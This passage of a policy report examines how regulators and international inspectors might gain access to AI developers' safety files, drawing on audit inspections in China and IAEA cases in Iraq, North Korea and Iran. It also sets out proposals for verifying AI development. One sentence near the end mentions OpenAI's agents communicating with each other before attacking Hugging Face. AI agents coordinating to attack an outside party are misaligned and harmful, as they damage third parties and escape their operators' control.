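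American inspectors still have access, though some officials doubt its quality. In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement, and the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026). The Chinese regulators' short statement mentions continued cooperation but no dispute (Yicai, *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯*, 2026). A visit arranged months ahead doesn't show whether inspectors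 see everything on an ordinary day.

### Why the pressure worked

Williams attributed China's agreement to the leverage Congress had created with the 2020 law. She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her. China had refused for more than ten years and agreed within 20 months of the law's passage. Its economy was also slowing in 2022, and its leaders wanted to reassure investors, so the law may have worked partly because it came at a good moment.

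Three features of the law probably mattered most. It threatened American listings, which many of the companies valued because they could raise money from some of the world's richest investors. It set a date for the ban, so Beijing could not keep delaying without consequences. And it let the PCAOB alone decide whether its access was good enough. Chinese officials could argue with the PCAOB, but they could not appoint an arbitrator or avoid the ban by offering only most of the papers.

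The law also threatened the interests of people with influence over the Chinese government. Auditing firms have little such influence, but a ban would have hurt Alibaba and many of China's other best-known companies at once. The government could then relent without repealing any law, because its own laws allowed it to approve disclosure.

Even this pressure did not open every company's files to inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, such as the cost of staying listed, but leaving also kept their future audit papers from American inspectors. A company with sensitive enough files may prefer to leave a market rather than let inspectors read them.

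AI developers differ in how exposed they are to the same kind of pressure:

| Condition | Chinese companies in New York, 2022 | American developer in the EU | Chinese developer selling a service abroad | Chinese developer that only releases its models for download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm values the market | Mostly yes | Yes | Often | Much less |
| The penalty has a date | Yes, a ban after three years | Fines can follow a missed deadline, but no ban has a set date | Only if the country passes such a law | A ban would not remove existing copies |
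| The regulator alone judges access | Yes | The Commission decides first, and EU courts can overrule it | Depends on the country | The regulator can judge, but has little to take away |

### American developers in Europe

The EU is a large, rich market, so American developers have good reason to stay in it. But they can delay a product there more easily than a company can leave a stock exchange. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its next image-capable model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

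The European Commission can demand files, fine a developer that refuses and restrict its models. But no law requires it to impose a ban after a set period without access, so a developer can hope officials will back down. European lawmakers could copy the American approach by forbidding a developer to launch its next model if the Commission finds that it has lacked adequate access for, say, six months. A three-year limit would be far too long, since developers now replace their best models within months.

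The larger difference is between the governments that object. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep raising money in New York. Washington similarly wants American developers to sell in Europe, but it can threaten tariffs if the Commission presses them too hard, as President Trump has done over Europe's digital rules.

The United States has no general blocking statute for AI safety files, but some of its laws could have a similar effect. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communications providers from giving the content of users' messages to foreign governments. Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled, but a developer could cite it to withhold the parts of an incident log that contain them. The developer could usually remove those conversations and release the rest of the log.

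Export controls can be much more abrupt. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its employees, to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The company suspended access for everyone because that was easier than working out who was foreign. The restrictions were temporary and applied to models, not documents. But a similar order covering technical records could put a developer in conflict with the European AI Office, and the developer would probably obey the government that could shut down its whole business.

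### Chinese developers and open models

A foreign regulator has some leverage over a Chinese developer that sells access to its model abroad, because the developer could lose those customers. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is also still listed in New York. Congress could in theory require listed companies to give access to AI safety files as well as audit papers, but the 2020 law covers only financial audits.

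Such a threat works only if the developer believes that disclosing its files will keep it in the market. Chinese companies listed in New York had reason to believe this in 2022, because the law let them stay listed if inspectors could get access. A Chinese AI developer may expect Washington to ban its models anyway. If so, it would gain nothing by handing over an embarrassing log.

The hardest cases are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Their developers can reach users in a country without having an office, a representative or a paying customer there. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of British MPs, notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models and that these models are difficult to control after release. A ban might stop businesses from using new versions, but it could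 not recall the copies people already have.

The Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the authority had not received the answers it wanted, and Italians could still download the model itself.

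Open release helps inspectors because anyone with enough computing power can test the weights without asking the developer and examine the model's internal workings in more depth than most outside evaluators of American models can. But the download does not include the developer's incident log or the tests it ran before release.

Governments have more leverage over the companies that use or host an open model. A regulator could forbid banks and hospitals to use the model unless its developer had shown the safety files to an approved inspector, and could apply the same rule to cloud companies that host it. The cloud companies don't have the files, but they could refuse to offer the model until the developer produced them. This would matter to a developer that wanted foreign business, but much less to one that released models for prestige or to help Chinese industry.

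### The White House request to withhold models from Britain

In September 2026, the US government interrupted a foreign body's access to American models without using a blocking statute. Kelly, citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. An American official told Politico the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

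The request concerned early access to models, and the American official described it as standing policy for every new frontier model. The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, perhaps because American testers had already finished with it. None of these reports mentions incident logs, safety cases or other internal files, so the request is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a foreign demand for documents.

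The institute had also not been given access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released on September 1. Anthropic told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It isn't clear whether Anthropic restricted access on its own or at the US government's request.

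The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). A developer that complied with the White House request therefore broke no British law and did not face conflicting orders from the two governments.

Britain got its access back through diplomacy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He was confident about this but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK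 To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution is fair, since the White House withdrew and restored the access within weeks and could withdraw it again.

The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but has not promised it the right to see anything. In August, Narayan had declined to rule out compulsory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In late November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

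The MPs' committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session that would create a regulator separate from the institute and require developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could also delay or prohibit a model's deployment. A developer could then tell the White House that British law required it to share the model. That would be a good answer to an informal request, but a much weaker one to a binding order like the one Anthropic received in June.

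Britain would also be threatening to close a smaller market than the EU's, and a developer might simply launch late in Britain. Several countries could put more revenue at risk by setting the same condition together. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of his aims is for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. But the United States and China are both G20 members, and Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

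## When states refuse international inspectors

When a state refuses inspectors, no court can force it to comply. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. A company that withholds files from an inspector risks a court order, a fine or the loss of a market, but an inspection right against a state depends on how other states respond to a refusal.

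Nuclear inspectors have long experience of such refusals. Most work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They also sign safeguards agreements that require them to declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

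### Four days in a Baghdad car park

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction as a condition of the ceasefire. It sent the IAEA to find and dismantle the nuclear programme, and kept an embargo on Iraqi oil in the meantime. In August, after inspectors caught Iraq hiding equipment, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites and records.

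The agency's sixth team arrived on September 22 to look for documents. Within two days, it found papers describing an advanced secret effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of them back by force. At a second building, soldiers stopped 44 inspectors from leaving with what they had found, and the team spent four days in the car park with the files. Iraq complained in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991) that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. The objection was weak because the Council had demanded records without exempting personnel files, and a list of metallurgists helps show who was building what.

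The inspectors gave interviews by satellite phone from the car park. President George H. W. Bush had already said that American warplanes might escort the UN's helicopters over Iraq. On September 28, Iraq let the team leave with the files after the two sides agreed to list them jointly.

Iraq gave way because keeping the papers could have prolonged the embargo or restarted a war it had just lost. Few inspectors will have that much force behind them, and even the team in Iraq missed an important file, a 198-page progress report that Iraq's weapon designers had issued on September 10, twelve days before the team arrived. According to the IAEA, the report covered a period missing from the seized papers. Iraq handed it over in 1995, after the man who had run its weapons programmes defected.

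Iraq later restricted visits to presidential sites and stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British planes bombed the country. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

The inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, 19 days after a new Security Council resolution and under the threat of an American invasion. They found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. A threat of force can get inspectors into a site, but a state has little reason to admit them if it expects to be attacked whatever they find.

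### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples and dated the extraction by measuring americium, which builds up in plutonium at a known rate. The results suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium on at least three occasions. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same batch. These findings meant that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared.

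Waste from the missing batches would help show how much plutonium North Korea had made. On February 9, 1993, the agency asked for more information and for access to two sites where it thought the waste was stored. It used the special inspection procedure, which is for cases where the agency cannot learn enough from a state's declarations and routine visits. The state has to agree to the extra access, but the board can declare it "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act at once. North Korea offered to keep discussing the discrepancies but refused entry, saying the sites were military.

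On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. On April 1, seven weeks after the request, the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred it to the Security Council. The IAEA says that a week later it offered arrangements to protect any military secrets at the two sites, and that North Korea did not respond. This suggests that North Korea may have had objections other than military secrecy.

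The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect, as WISE International reported. It still did not open the two sites. In March 1994, it also stopped inspectors from doing some agreed checks at a declared plant. That spring, it unloaded its reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how long the fuel had been in use, so the inspectors permanently lost that evidence.

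The special inspection procedure therefore produced a formal finding but did not get inspectors into the waste sites. The finding showed other governments that North Korea's declaration was unreliable and helped bring the United States into negotiations. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. But the deal postponed inspection of the waste sites until much of the first reactor had been built, and construction never got that far. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency does not appear to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since 1993.

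### The Additional Protocol and managed access

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked the material that states had declared, so a state could hide a programme by not declaring it. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to address this. A state that accepts such a protocol must also declare related research, uranium mines, the manufacture of key equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also swab surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

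More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, though none was required to. The protocol does not let inspectors enter by force. Its main advantage is that it makes requests for access more routine, so the agency can visit an undeclared building without first accusing the state of cheating.

The nuclear protocol also lets a state ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists typical restrictions. The state may cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers from offices, and limit the analysis of samples to the chemicals in question. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Under the nuclear protocol, the restrictions must still let the agency do what it needs to rule out undeclared activity.

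These methods suit inspectors who are looking for physical things. A chemical inspector can sample a tank without reading the papers in the next room, but an inspector of AI safety files has to read the papers and computer records themselves. An AI treaty would have to restrict access differently, for instance by letting inspectors choose 50 incident reports at random and read them on the state's premises with working passwords covered. It would also have to require that inspectors can still answer the safety question under these restrictions, because otherwise a state could cover all the relevant information.

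### The inspection no state has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears to grant a much stronger right. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot veto it. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the demand is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The accused state can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, though they can watch the exits.

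No member is publicly known to have used this right, although governments have often accused each other of cheating. One reason is that the accuser risks embarrassment. It may have to reveal how it learned of a suspicious site, and if the accused clears the site in those four and a half days, the inspectors will find nothing and the accused will claim innocence. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Governments have also had gentler options, such as asking for an explanation. Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes the first one look more hostile.

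Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but the effect is hard to measure. An AI treaty could avoid much of the problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections, as American and Russian nuclear arms treaties have done. Inspections would then be routine, and neither side would have to accuse the other to request one.

### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

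In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections. By November 19, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day, the agency's board asked Iran for a detailed account of its uranium, and Iran declared the agreement over. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026), Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power plant during the reporting period. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency could no longer determine how much uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan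 where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles carried.

Iran argues that it cannot open its sites while it is under attack. This argument deserves some weight, since anything inspectors learn about a hidden stockpile could help someone bomb it. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. But Iran has also kept inspectors out of facilities that the 2025 attacks did not hit. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the agency sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites.

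On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new penalty, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After a similar referral in 2006, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. Those sanctions returned in 2025, so Iran was already under them when it refused access in 2026.

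In its latest report, dated November 13, the agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. It is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attacks, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit on the day the attacks began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. It now encourages Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

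At the board's meeting on November 19, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

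### Proposals to inspect AI development

No treaty yet gives international inspectors a right to enter AI data centres or read developers' safety files. Most current proposals focus on the specialised chips used to train and run large models, because chips are easier to count than ideas or software.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban large-scale training but let existing AI services continue, so inspectors would have to distinguish between them. Thousands of chips training one model usually have to exchange large amounts of data continually, while a much smaller group of chips can answer a user's question. The draft would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical without anyone reading the developer's code. Inspectors could also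 monitor power use, heat and network traffic from outside the building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitoring the gates of data centres so that nobody can secretly move chips in or out, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. A good precedent is the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where American inspectors monitored the gates from 1988 to 2009. But both governments had agreed to those checks, and a state could expel gate inspectors as North Korea expelled the IAEA's.

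Gate monitors cannot find a data centre that a state has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for undeclared centres using satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. It also proposes that inspectors compare declared buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms. The main concern it raises is training spread over many small sites, which are harder to spot from above. Tracking each chip from the factory, or a report from an engineer, could still expose this training.

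Governments may accept inspectors more readily if the inspectors see very little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This would protect trade secrets fairly well, but the inspectors would learn nothing about how the developer's models behave.

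| Evidence | What it could show | How a state could withhold or confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings that use a lot of power | Put the chips underground or spread them among ordinary buildings |
| Foreign suppliers' records | How many chips and cooling systems the country bought | Smuggle them in or make its own |
| Power and network measurements inside a data centre | How heavily the chips are working and how closely they are connected | Refuse the meters or mix different kinds of work |
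| Cameras, gate checks and rack inspections | Whether anyone has moved or altered chips | Expel the inspectors |
| Evaluation results, incident logs and safety cases | Whether a model is dangerous and what its developer knew | Refuse, edit, delete or classify them |

Satellite images and foreign suppliers' records are the hardest evidence for a state to withhold, because other governments can collect them without its permission. Cameras and meters do need the state's permission, but inspectors notice immediately when a camera stops transmitting, whereas they may never notice that someone has deleted an incident log.

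Physical evidence is better at showing how much computing a state is doing than why. Reinforcement learning makes the purpose harder to identify, because much of the work consists of running a model and scoring what it does, which can look like ordinary use from outside. A treaty that limits computing power could rely largely on physical evidence, but one that requires developers to make their models safe could not. Two data centres may use the same amount of electricity while one developer fixes a dangerous fault and the other ignores it. Satellites could not have shown that OpenAI's agents were communicating with each other before they attacked Hugging Face.

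The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, as they were in North Korea, where samples contradicted the declaration. Suppose a state declares that a data centre spent 30 days training one model on 20,000 chips and did nothing else. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the centre should have used about 20,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the meter shows 60,000, the declared training accounts for only a third of the electricity. Inspectors could not learn from the meter what the safety files contain, but they would have good reason to ask for them and for that month's computing records, and the state would find it hard to pass off a refusal as routine secrecy.
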